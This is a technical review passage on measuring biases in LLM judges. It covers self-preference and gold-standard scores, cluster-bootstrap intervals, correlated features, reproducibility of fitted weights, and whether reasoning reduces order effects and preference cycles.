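### Trusted labels

Trusted verdicts on the same pairs give the analyst a direct measure of quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate a gold standard gives them. Their gold standard is the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 pairs.

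Using a gold standard can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave the same Qwen answers 50.0%. Qwen seems to favour itself when its verdicts are compared with Llama's, but its win rate for its own answers is below the gold win rate of 54.5%, which gives it a DBG score of −2.2 points.

The DBG score is the difference between two win rates, so it understates self-preference in lopsided comparisons. QwQ-32B scored 0.6 points because its win rate was 93.0% by its own judgments and 92.4% by the gold standard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8 points, with win rates of 53.8% and 49.0%. The second score is eight times the first, but in log-odds the gaps are about 0.19 and 0.09, a ratio of only about two.

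The score also counts every kind of disagreement with the gold standard as self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had a DBG score of 41.7 points when its opponent was Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that guessed at random would give its own answers 50% of the wins, so it would score 42 points if the gold standard gave them 8%.

In a regression, the analyst can add the trusted verdict as another feature, so that the weight on authorship no longer absorbs all the quality the other features miss. This helps only to the extent that the trusted verdicts are accurate and don't reflect the judge's own tastes. A gold panel that likes long answers as much as the judge does will count length as quality.

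Xu and colleagues use a small number of trusted labels to decide whether to correct for a feature at all. Their rule applies the correction only if the corrected fit agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. In tests with 60 pools, it never approved a harmful correction with ten or more labels, which puts the true rate of harmful approvals for a pool below about 6%. But it approved only 34% of useful corrections with ten labels and 59% with 40. The rule can protect a ranking, but it does not estimate the size of the bias. Xu and colleagues tested it on wording, and nobody has shown that it works as well for authorship.

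### Another model's wrong answer

If a judge cannot answer a question, it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It will then often choose its own wrong answer, even if it has no preference for its own text.

This can produce a false authorship weight even when the regression includes perfect quality labels. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with reference answers. On easy questions its own answer is better, and it picks that answer with log-odds of 2. On hard questions its own answer is worse, and it picks at random, with log-odds of 0. If we code quality as +1 when the judge's answer is better and −1 when it is worse, the weights q for quality and a for authorship must satisfy

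q + a = 2 and −q + a = 0

so both weights are 1. The regression reports a self-preference of 1.0 in a judge that has none.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for self-preference on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer. They measure how often the judge votes for its own answer, then replace that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference and measure again. They count only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second as self-preference. They call this control the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

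In the example above, substitute answers would also get log-odds of 2 on easy questions and 0 on hard ones. If the analyst adds these answers to the data and gives quality a separate weight for each kind of question, the authorship weight falls to zero.

Across 37,448 comparisons, nine datasets and 16 models, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. But even without self-preference, an unsure judge votes for wrong answers perhaps a third or half of the time. This puts the uncontrolled measure far above zero, so the percentage makes the remaining effect look smaller than it is. Some of the remaining effects are large in absolute terms. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference on the same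 test was only 0.3 points.

The control also reverses the finding by Chen and colleagues that small models favour themselves most. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data that accompanied the DBG study. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Larger Qwen2.5 models voted for their own inferior answers more often than for other models', by 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The 14-billion model's DBG score was only 2.1 points, perhaps because the score averages over all questions, so votes that a judge wrongly gives to its worse answers can cancel votes that it wrongly withholds from its better ones.

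Replacing a judge's own inferior answer with a substitute isolates self-preference only if the two answers are equally bad. This is easier to ensure in mathematics than in writing, where two summaries can both lose to a reference by different margins. On two news datasets, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 17.8 and 22.8 points less often than the substitutes. GPT-4 may be biased against its own summaries, or the substitutes may have been better.

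Even on multiple-choice questions, a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it rates that answer as correct, not because it wrote it. A fairer substitute gives the same wrong answer in different words. Roytburg and colleagues report similar but less certain results when they use only substitutes of this kind.

### Does authorship belong among the weights?

Judges may prefer their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. If recognition drives the preference, authorship should have its own weight for each judge, because two responses with identical measured features would still get different verdicts. Rewriting the responses should weaken this preference by hiding who wrote them. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same attractive style,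 Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting also removes any stylistic features the judge likes, so the fall does not show that recognition was the cause.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed another explanation in the same year, that judges favor text that is predictable to them. A model gives its own kind of writing low perplexity, meaning that it assigns high probability to each next token. In the crossed panel of Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in their own family's responses as to tokens in other responses. Adding this predictability to the regression cut the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.30 to 0.12.

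If familiarity causes self-preference, the feature to include is the judge's log-probability for each response. Unlike authorship, it would also predict a preference for another model's text when that text is familiar to the judge. The 61% is not the share of self-preference that familiarity causes, since text may be predictable because it is clear, or a third property may make it both clear and predictable. The remaining 0.12 is still statistically significant, so dropping authorship from the regression would be premature. Many commercial providers don't return the log-probability of a supplied text, so this approach mostly works only with open-weight judges.

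When a judge is uncertain because it cannot answer a question, its verdict depends less on quality. An authorship weight does not capture this, because it shifts every verdict toward the judge's own answers. The analyst should therefore let the quality weight vary with question difficulty and use substitute answers to check whether any authorship effect remains. None remains for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but for several larger models the effect is too large to leave out.

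Telling a judge who wrote something may also change its verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose from ready-made story elements. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 of 200 elements, 30 times. The same models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

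Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, but Kimi's selections also scored well with nearly every other judge. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. With those two included, the average was 0.18 points, though it was not significant in a statistical model that let self-preference differ between judges. Those differences were large, so the lack of a significant average effect does not show that each judge is fair.

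The researchers matched selections that a judge had scored about equally, then labeled each one as either the judge's own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whether or not the label was true. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

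Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge should find its own choices familiar. However, every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so none contained text in the judge's own style that it could find predictable. The blind result therefore provides little evidence about ordinary responses. The judges also scored selections one at a time, and the results may differ when a judge compares two responses.

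A regression on blind verdicts doesn't need an authorship weight to account for labels, provided that the responses don't name their author. Deleting phrases such as "As Claude, I" before the judge sees them helps meet this condition. If the judge sees labels, as it may when a model reviews its own draft, the regression needs a separate column for the label. A label, unlike true authorship, can change while the text stays the same, so showing the judge each pair with the labels both ways round identifies the label's weight.

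## How certain and how reproducible the fitted weights are

Even a regression with the right variables gives somewhat different weights on a new set of prompts. The default standard errors in statistical software are meant to estimate this variation, but they assume that all verdicts are independent, and verdicts on the same prompt usually are not.

### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster bootstrap estimates the variation by imitating the collection of new prompts. For a dataset of 500 prompts, the analyst does the following:

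1. Draw 500 prompts at random with replacement. Some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Each drawn prompt brings its responses, its feature values and all its verdicts, in both orders and with every repeat.
2. Run the whole analysis again on the new dataset, including the order term, the strength of any penalty and any selection of features.
3. Record every weight, the ratios of interest and the rank of each feature.
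4. Repeat the first three steps at least several hundred times. For each quantity, the middle 95% of the recorded values is its 95% interval.

Feature selection should be repeated in every resample, because a different sample might have led to a different list of features. If the analyst keeps the ten features that best predicted the original verdicts and refits only their weights, the intervals leave out this source of uncertainty and are too narrow. Liu and colleagues' software drops bias terms that the data cannot identify, and they redo that selection in every resample. They keep the units of length fixed so that a weight means the same thing in every refit. If the analysis uses cross-validation, all copies of a prompt must go into the same fold, or the fit will be tested on prompts that were also used to train it.

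Ratios of weights need their own intervals because they are unstable when the denominator is small. If the length weight changes sign in some resamples, the ratio of correctness to length jumps between large positive and large negative values and is better left out. A rank is easier to summarise, for example by saying that correctness outranks length in 96% of resamples.

The number of prompts matters more than the number of verdicts. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, the 9,726 verdicts in UltraFeedback cover 9,010 prompts, while the 9,706 in MT-Bench cover only 80. They require more prompts than fitted parameters for intervals that account for the clustering of verdicts by prompt. A regression with 87 feature weights would not meet this requirement on MT-Bench.

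### What ten verdicts per prompt are worth

Suppose an analyst has ten verdicts on each of 500 prompts, and two verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6. Compared with 5,000 independent verdicts, the variance of an average rises by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.6 = 6.4

The dataset therefore carries as much information as 5,000/6.4, or about 780, independent verdicts. Unlimited repeats on the same prompts would raise that number only to 500/0.6, or about 830. A standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of √6.4, or about 2.5.

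For feature weights, the relevant correlation is the one that remains between verdicts after accounting for the features. The factor of 6.4 then applies roughly to any feature whose difference is the same in all ten verdicts. Length and correctness are examples when all ten verdicts compare the same two responses.

The naive standard error of the order term, b, can be too large. If each prompt has five verdicts in each order, whatever those verdicts have in common cancels when the analyst compares the two orders. The variance of b is then about 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times the naive estimate, so the naive standard error is about 1.6 times too large. Multiplying every standard error by 2.5 would make this one less accurate, whereas resampling prompts works for both the order term and the feature weights.

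### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of interval in simulations with known true values. On each prompt, five simulated judges compared the same two responses, drawn from eight chatbots. The judges had order, length and family effects, and the hidden noise in their verdicts had a correlation of 0.6 within each prompt. The verdicts themselves are less correlated than the noise, so this 0.6 is not the same as the one in the example above. They ran 100 simulations at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000 verdicts, and counted how often a 95% interval for one chatbot's chance of beating another contained the true value.

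| Fit | How the intervals treat verdicts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All bias terms | Clustered by prompt | 94.4–95.2% |
| All bias terms | Independent | 82.8–84.1% |
| No bias terms | Clustered by prompt | 55.3%, falling to 36.3% |

The clustered intervals came from a formula that sums each prompt's contribution before computing the variance, not from a bootstrap, but both methods treat the prompt as the unit. The coverage of 83–84% is consistent with standard errors about 1.4 times too small.

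In the last row, coverage fell as the number of verdicts rose from 1,000 to 10,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the wrong values. When the simulated judges had no biases, the same fit reached 95.6% coverage.

Feature weights can have the same problem. In the example from the opening section, leaving out authorship turned a true length weight of −0.2 into an estimate near +0.1. If the standard error is 0.2 with 500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 and includes the true weight. With 50,000 prompts it runs from 0.06 to 0.14, and the analyst confidently reports that the judge favors longer answers. A bootstrap would give the same interval, because authorship is missing from every resample.

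Correcting for one bias may not be enough. With 10,000 verdicts, the fit with all the bias terms picked the truly best chatbot in 96 of 100 simulations. The fit with only a length term, which recovered the ranking better than any other single correction, picked it in 12 of 100.

### Correlated features

When two features are strongly correlated, their fitted weights can change a great deal from sample to sample while the predictions hardly change. Suppose length and detail, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.95 and true weights of 0.3 each. Suppose also that each weight would have a standard error of 0.05 if the features were uncorrelated. The correlation multiplies this by 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or 3.2, which raises it to 0.16. One sample might then give weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and the next 0.1 and 0.5. But the errors in the two weights mostly cancel in their sum,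 which stays near 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05.

If response A is one standard deviation above B on both features, both fits predict the same log-odds, 0.6. Most real pairs are like this, so the predictions look stable. But they differ for a response that is long only because of padding, which may be the case the analyst wants to know about.

Many of the 87 attributes used by Cao and colleagues overlap, such as depth, breadth, detail, elaboration and verbosity. Depth has the smallest average weight of all 87, more likely because similar attributes already account for it than because it has little effect on the judges' verdicts. In another experiment, they fitted weights to outside labels, such as human preferences, for four judges. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points compared with using all 87. The cosine similarity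 between the short and long lists of weights, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, was only 0.57 to 0.60. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the short list sets 81 weights to zero, but the two lists still predict almost equally well.

The analyst can report one weight for a group of correlated features. For length and detail, this weight is 0.6, the rise in log-odds when both increase by one standard deviation, reported with a bootstrap interval. The groups are best chosen from the correlations between features before the analyst looks at the weights. An analyst who has already seen the weights may be tempted to merge only the features with awkward results.

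The other option is to refit the model with slightly different penalties or feature lists, keep the versions whose errors on held-out prompts are close to the lowest, and report the range of each weight across them. If the length weight runs from 0 to 0.6, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the judge rewards length at all.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, fitted a model that predicts simulated human ratings from ten rubric scores. They refitted it 20 times, varying the penalty by up to 20% and also changing how flexible the model's curves were. Truthfulness and instruction following stayed among the most important scores, and honesty among the least. However, they measured importance as one minus the p-value, which is close to 1 for any effect that clearly differs from zero, even a small one. Honesty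 may also have scored low only because truthfulness already covers it.

### Reproducible weights from 50,013 pairs

The main experiment by Cao and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that a judge's weights can be reproducible. They took 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 models judge which response in each pair was better overall. In separate calls, each model judged which response had more of each of the 87 attributes. The attribute questions were asked with the responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

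An attribute judgment counts as +1 or −1 if the judge names the same response in both orders, and as 0 if the answer changes with the order or the judge doesn't pick a response. The two smallest judges, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, chose slot B about 80% of the time on these questions, so the main analysis leaves them out. Among the other 19 judges, only 27% to 64% of attribute judgments were usable, depending on the judge.

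For each judge, a logistic regression with a ridge penalty predicted the overall verdicts from the attribute judgments. To test reproducibility, Cao and colleagues fitted the 87 weights separately on each half of the data and correlated the two sets. A correlation of r between them implies a correlation of 2r/(1 + r) between weights fitted to two full-size datasets, which is the usual measure of split-half reliability.

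| Weights compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same judge, two halves of the data | 0.837–0.973 |
| Same judge, corrected to the full size | 0.911–0.986 |
| Different judges, each with its own attribute judgments | 0.609 on average |
| Different judges, all with the same attribute judgments | 0.575 on average |
| Simulated judges with identical true weights | 0.944 on average |

The last row shows how similar the judges' weights would be if they differed only by sampling noise. The real weights are much less similar, and on 85 of the 87 attributes they vary more between judges than noise would normally produce.

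A judge may call a response clearer because it prefers that response, and the regression would then find that clarity predicts its verdicts. In the row with the same attribute judgments for everyone, the majority view of the 19 judges replaces each judge's own attribute judgments, which reduces this circularity. Reliability remained high, at 0.87 to 0.95, and accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 82.2% to 82.0%. But the sizes of some weights depend a lot on whose attribute judgments are used. In units of a judge's average absolute weight, harmfulness went from −5.7 to −2.5 and calibration from 1.9 to 3.3.

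These reliabilities also depend on having 50,000 pairs. When Cao and colleagues fitted the 87 weights within single datasets, reliability ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. Under the general version of the correction formula, a typical judge's reliability of 0.96 on the full collection implies about 0.66 on 4,000 pairs and about 0.19 on 500. The eight datasets with 4,000 pairs averaged 0.55, a little below the predicted 0.66. An analyst with 500 prompts should therefore not expect stable weights on 87 features, and needs a much shorter list or grouped features.

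MT-Bench had the highest reliability of any single dataset, 0.78, but that figure may be too high. Its 4,000 pairs come from only 80 prompts, so splitting by pair would put the same prompts in both halves and make the weights look more reproducible than they are. Splitting by prompt avoids this, and the bootstrap resamples prompts for the same reason.

### Do judges disagree because their weights differ?

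Cao and colleagues also looked for differences in priorities without fitting any weights. They selected cases in which two judges gave usable judgments on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

The 14.5% depends on how the cases are chosen. It rises to 20.8% if the minimum number of shared attributes is five and falls to 7.5% if the minimum is 40. Without the two judges that favoured slot B, it is about 12%. Cao and colleagues mention unresolved attributes, the size of the differences, unmeasured qualities and noise as possible causes besides different priorities. Order effects are another possible cause, since a judge that leans towards the first slot and one that leans towards the second will often disagree about a close pair.

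Judges also agree least about the attributes with the largest weights. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 77% of their usable judgments for the quarter of attributes with the largest weights, compared with 87% for the quarter with the smallest. For the correctness of the final answer, they agreed on only 66%. So some disagreements that seem to come from different priorities are disagreements about the responses themselves.

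The differences in weights have a modest effect on predictions. Giving every judge the weights of Qwen3.5-27B while keeping each judge's own attribute judgments lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%. Two lists of weights with a correlation of about 0.6 can evidently predict the same winner most of the time, as expected when many attributes overlap.

### What high reliability leaves untested

A high split-half reliability means that the same regression on the same kind of data gives nearly the same weights, not that the regression has the right form. For example, the judge in the section on cycles picks correctness, clarity or warmth at random on each call, and its preferences on some prompts form a cycle. Fitting its verdicts in two large halves of a varied dataset would still give nearly identical weights.

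Unlike the attribute judgments, the judge gave each overall verdict in this experiment only once, with the responses in a single display order. The regression constant therefore combines the judge's average lean toward one slot with any unmeasured advantage of the responses shown there. If the lean varies between kinds of prompt, it distorts both halves of the data in the same way, so reliability stays high.

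Without repeated judgments of the same pairs, we also can't tell how good an accuracy of 82% is. If a judge contradicts itself on 30% of pairs when asked again, no model can predict more than about 82% of its verdicts. If the judge almost never contradicts itself, most of the 18% error must come from missing features, lost information about the size of differences, or preferences that aren't additive.

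The experiment does not test additivity directly, because it doesn't compare verdicts on three responses to the same prompt. The regression does not require additivity, because its +1, 0 and −1 coding makes it a case of the additive difference model, which can produce preference cycles. MT-Bench would be well suited to looking for cycles, since it has answers from six chatbots to each prompt, but the analyst would have to collect the overall verdicts again with the answers in reverse order.

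### A test against other formulas

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, come closer to testing the formula. They had models choose between two options, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. The options were drugs in one theme, rated for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and policies and software in the others. Each problem appeared with the options in both positions and the attributes in two orders, and the models answered each version three times.

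The study tested four models, each in two settings. For every combination of model, setting and theme, a logistic regression was fitted to 4,800 answers on 400 problems. On 100 new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all four attributes equally. This is near the limit of about 84% for any rule that always predicts the same option for a problem, because two answers to different versions or repeats of the same problem agreed only 73% of the time.

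Freedman and Toni then fitted two more flexible models to the same choices. The first gives each attribute separate weights for one-step differences (such as low against medium) and two-step differences. The second is a smoothed table with its own probability for every combination of the four differences, so it allows any interaction between attributes.

| Model | Choices predicted | Same top attribute as the ordinary regression |
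|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 80.4% | – |
| Separate weights for one and two steps | 80.5% | 95.8% |
| Table of all combinations | 80.6% | 92.5% |

The top attribute contributes most to the predicted choice. The flexible models rarely change it and predict hardly any better, so the simple weights are a good summary of these choices, though not quite an exact one. Separate weights for one and two steps reduced the prediction error by just over 1% for drugs and software, but not for policies. This suggests that a two-step difference does not count for exactly twice as much as a one-step difference, and even a small departure from proportionality breaks additivity.

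When Freedman and Toni changed the options, the fitted weights also predicted these models' choices better than the models' own explanations did. They asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most, and its answer matched the regression's top attribute only 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, they neutralised one of the attributes by setting it to medium for both options. The choice changed in 59.6% of cases when they neutralised the regression's attribute, and in 30.6% when they neutralised the one the model had named.

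As another check, they replaced durability with an attribute that should not matter, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, and the regression ranked it first in less than 2% of cases. Analysts can easily do the same with their own fits. If an irrelevant feature gets a large weight, something is wrong with the data or the model.

Predicting choices with the formula is much easier in this setting than when models judge real responses, because the options consist only of the four attributes, with no style, authorship or unmeasured quality to leave out. The experiment also illustrates how treating repeated answers to the same problem as independent can make intervals too narrow. In a further test with six attributes, the regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices, with an interval of 82.5% to 86.6% that treats 1,200 answers to 100 problems as independent. Freedman and Toni resampled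 whole problems for a closely related measure, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer matched the prediction. That interval ran from 82% to 95%, about three times as wide.

### New versions and new prompts

Fitted weights describe one version of a judge under one prompt. The closest available evidence on new versions comes from Cao and colleagues, who compare successive releases. They list each judge's three largest positive weights, using the same attribute judgments for every judge.

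| Judge | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Calibration (0.41) | Strategy quality (0.40) | Instruction adherence (0.38) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Calibration (0.45) | Instruction adherence (0.37) | Strategy quality (0.35) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Constraint satisfaction (0.31) | Strategy quality (0.29) | Empathy (0.29) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Instruction adherence (0.52) | Strategy quality (0.41) | Final-answer correctness (0.33) |

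The two Qwen models have nearly the same priorities. The Gemma models differ more. Satisfying constraints and following instructions swap places, which may mean little because the two features overlap so much, but that overlap makes it harder to explain why empathy dropped out of the top three. Gemma 4's larger weights may only reflect less noise, so it is safer to compare versions by the ratios between their weights than by the sizes of the weights.

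Changing the prompt also changes the weights, and not always in the intended direction. Cao and colleagues added a rubric to four judges' prompts, naming the six attributes most useful for predicting a dataset's reference labels. All four judges then agreed with the labels more often. The table shows the cosine similarity between each judge's weights and the weights that best predict the labels.

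| Judge | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Qwen3.5-4B became more accurate while its weights moved away from the target. For all four judges, the original attribute judgments predicted the new verdicts less well than the old verdicts, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Those attribute judgments did not change with the prompt, so the rubric may have changed how the judges read the responses as well as what they rewarded.

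When the judge's version or prompt changes, an analyst can run the new judge on a fixed set of pairs, in both orders, and refit the weights. Each bootstrap resample should use the same prompts for the old and new fits, because this gives a narrower interval for the change in each weight than two separate bootstraps would.

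## Whether judges that reason first give steadier verdicts

With chain-of-thought prompting, users can get any language model to explain its choice before answering. Developers train reasoning models to work through problems at length before they answer. Users can often adjust how much these models reason, or switch the reasoning off.

Comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated ordinary model reveals little about reasoning, since the two differ in many other ways. Having one model judge the same pairs with and without reasoning is more informative. The results differ across order effects, cycles and run-to-run disagreement.

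### Order effects

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can turn on and off. Each model judged pairs of responses in both orders. The pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better response is known. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B chose the same response in both orders for 91.3% of pairs, compared with 83.4% with thinking off. Four other tests added an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses. Across all five tests, thinking raised average consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%.

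| RewardBench category | Same verdict after swap, thinking off | Thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and coding | 76.4% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Most of the gain in consistency came from mathematics and coding, where accuracy rose by almost as much. Reasoning probably helped there by letting the judge work out which response was right. The order of the responses changes fewer verdicts when the judge strongly prefers one of them, so the order term may not have shrunk. A better measure of order bias is the order term divided by a feature weight. The invented judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds for the first slot and 0.4 for each hundred words, so coming first is worth 125 extra words. If reasoning doubles both numbers,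 coming first is still worth 125 words.

Thinking took Qwen3-4B 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, about the same increase as judging each pair in both orders. It does not remove the need to judge both orders, because 8.7% of verdicts still changed when the order was swapped.

Feng and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. Their judges normally explained each verdict first, but in a follow-up they had to answer immediately. Most judges became less consistent on both the easy and the hard set. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed the same or improved.

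*Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges, seems to offer evidence on larger models, reporting that frontier and reasoning models lean less than small, cheap ones. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would each have a position bias below 0.05, measured as the distance between one half and the first slot's share of wins. Without ties, this is half the net lean. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the limit, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 had 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094.

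However, the audit switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek and capped Gemini's at 128 tokens to keep the judges comparable, so its results are for reasoning models that did little or no reasoning. The four models with the largest biases all had reasoning switched off: Qwen3-8B (0.192), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125), DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4. Models that rely on reasoning may judge worse without it, although Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini also had it off and their biases were only 0.004 and 0.013.

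The material being judged can affect the stability of verdicts more than whether the judge reasons first. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after a swap in order on 2.2% of the audit's pairs from JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. With reasoning, it changed its verdict on 47% of the research plans in *Tampered ML*.

### Which slot reasoning models favour

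*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models favour the response shown last. It compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family, on four sets of response pairs in which the better response is known. A judge's net lean on these pairs is its accuracy when the better response comes first minus its accuracy when that response comes second, so a negative value means the judge leans towards the last response.

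| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | −0.54 | −0.25 |
| Orca-DPO | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| Py-DPO | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| Truthy-DPO | −0.20 | −0.05 |

DeepSeek-R1 favours the last response, but DeepSeek-V3 does so more strongly on every dataset, so reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as the conclusion because their training examples are structured that way. When the researchers inserted a phrase such as "let me think about it" between the responses, the DeepSeek models chose the later one more often.

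A second comparison was between Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. On Emerton-DPO, the original leaned towards the first slot by 0.25 and the reasoning model leaned towards the last by 0.11. In the OSCAR data, however, the same reasoning model chose the first slot more than 99% of the time. An analyst can't assume that a lean measured on one dataset will have the same direction on another.

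DeepSeek-R1's order effect nearly disappeared on factual questions. On chemistry questions with ten options, it was right 92% of the time when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last. DeepSeek-V3 was right 57% and 37% of the time, respectively. This fits the RewardBench results, where thinking helped most when the judge could check the answer.

### More reasoning effort

Ebadian and colleagues had models judge 1,000 pairs of research plans at different effort settings. Every model picked the sound plan in both orders more often when it used more computation, though the gains shrank at higher settings. Claude Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest, so choosing a better model can help more than raising the effort.

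Order also affects the reasoning. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models wrote more reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound plan came second. One model called a plan's exclusion of failed runs a red flag in one order and praised it in the other. A detailed explanation is therefore not evidence that order didn't affect the verdict.

More reasoning effort doesn't always reduce bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu and colleagues tested judges that score one response against a rubric, and looked for bias from the order of the score options. For GPT-OSS-20B, the chi-squared statistic for this bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. This order effect is different from the one in pairwise judging.

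Raising the effort setting does not guarantee that a model reasons. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested one model on 18 forced-choice dilemmas, 40 times each at every effort level. The model could decide whether to reason, and it did so on none of the calls at one end of the effort range and on 21.8% at the other. Its tendency to choose the same slot regardless of content did not change, but reasoning could have removed that tendency on at most about a fifth of the calls.

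### Cycles

The evidence on cycles is older and less favourable. Xu and colleagues measured cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on AlpacaEval and also tested the judge when it had to explain its choice before answering. They used the set of three closely matched chatbots, which gives one triple of responses for each of the 805 instructions.

| | Direct answer | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same preference in both orders | 60% | 71% |
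| Triples with no order-dependent preference | 217 | 301 |
| Cycles among those triples | 1 | 1 |
| Cycles among the remaining triples | 22 of 588 | 46 of 504 |
| All violations, counting conflicting near-ties | 68 | 153 |

Having the judge explain first reduced the order effect but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. All the extra cycles came from triples in which order still changed at least one preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that explanations bring out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with a checklist in the prompt. Adding a checklist of yes/no questions left the number of cycles at 23 for direct answers but raised it from 47 to 52 when the judge explained first.

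The way they calculated preferences may explain part of the increase. As in the main experiment, they presumably averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders. Once a judge has written an explanation that favours A, it usually answers A with near certainty. If it favours A in one order and B in the other, the two probabilities average to about 50%, and which response counts as preferred depends on a tiny difference. Such near-random preferences produce cycles even if the judge has no cyclic criteria. They would also explain why 61 of the 85 additional violations involved near-ties. Calling the judge more times in each order would help show whether the extra cycles persist.

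There seems to be no comparable test of a current reasoning model. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off when they looked for cycles in newer models' moral choices. In the mixture study by Chawla and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 14B used about as many orderings as Qwen 2.5 14B on three of four tasks.

### Run-to-run disagreement

Reasoning before giving a verdict could make a judge's repeated verdicts more or less alike. The longer the text, the more likely sampling and rounding are to change its course. But different lines of reasoning can reach the same verdict, especially when one response contains an error the judge can check.

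Suppose reasoning doubles the strength of all the invented judge's preferences. On the close pair A and B, its chance of picking A rises from 62% to 73%, and the chance that two runs disagree falls only from 47% to 39%. On the lopsided pair A and C, disagreement falls from 15% to under 2%. A test of easy pairs would therefore overstate how much reasoning steadies verdicts on the close pairs that determine the ratios between weights.

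There is little direct evidence on whether reasoning first makes a judge's verdicts steadier. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, a higher effort setting did not make the 40 answers to each dilemma more concentrated on one option. However, the model seldom reasoned, and this measure does not separate order effects from noise. The repeated calls in *Reliability without Validity* mostly came from judges with reasoning switched off or capped.

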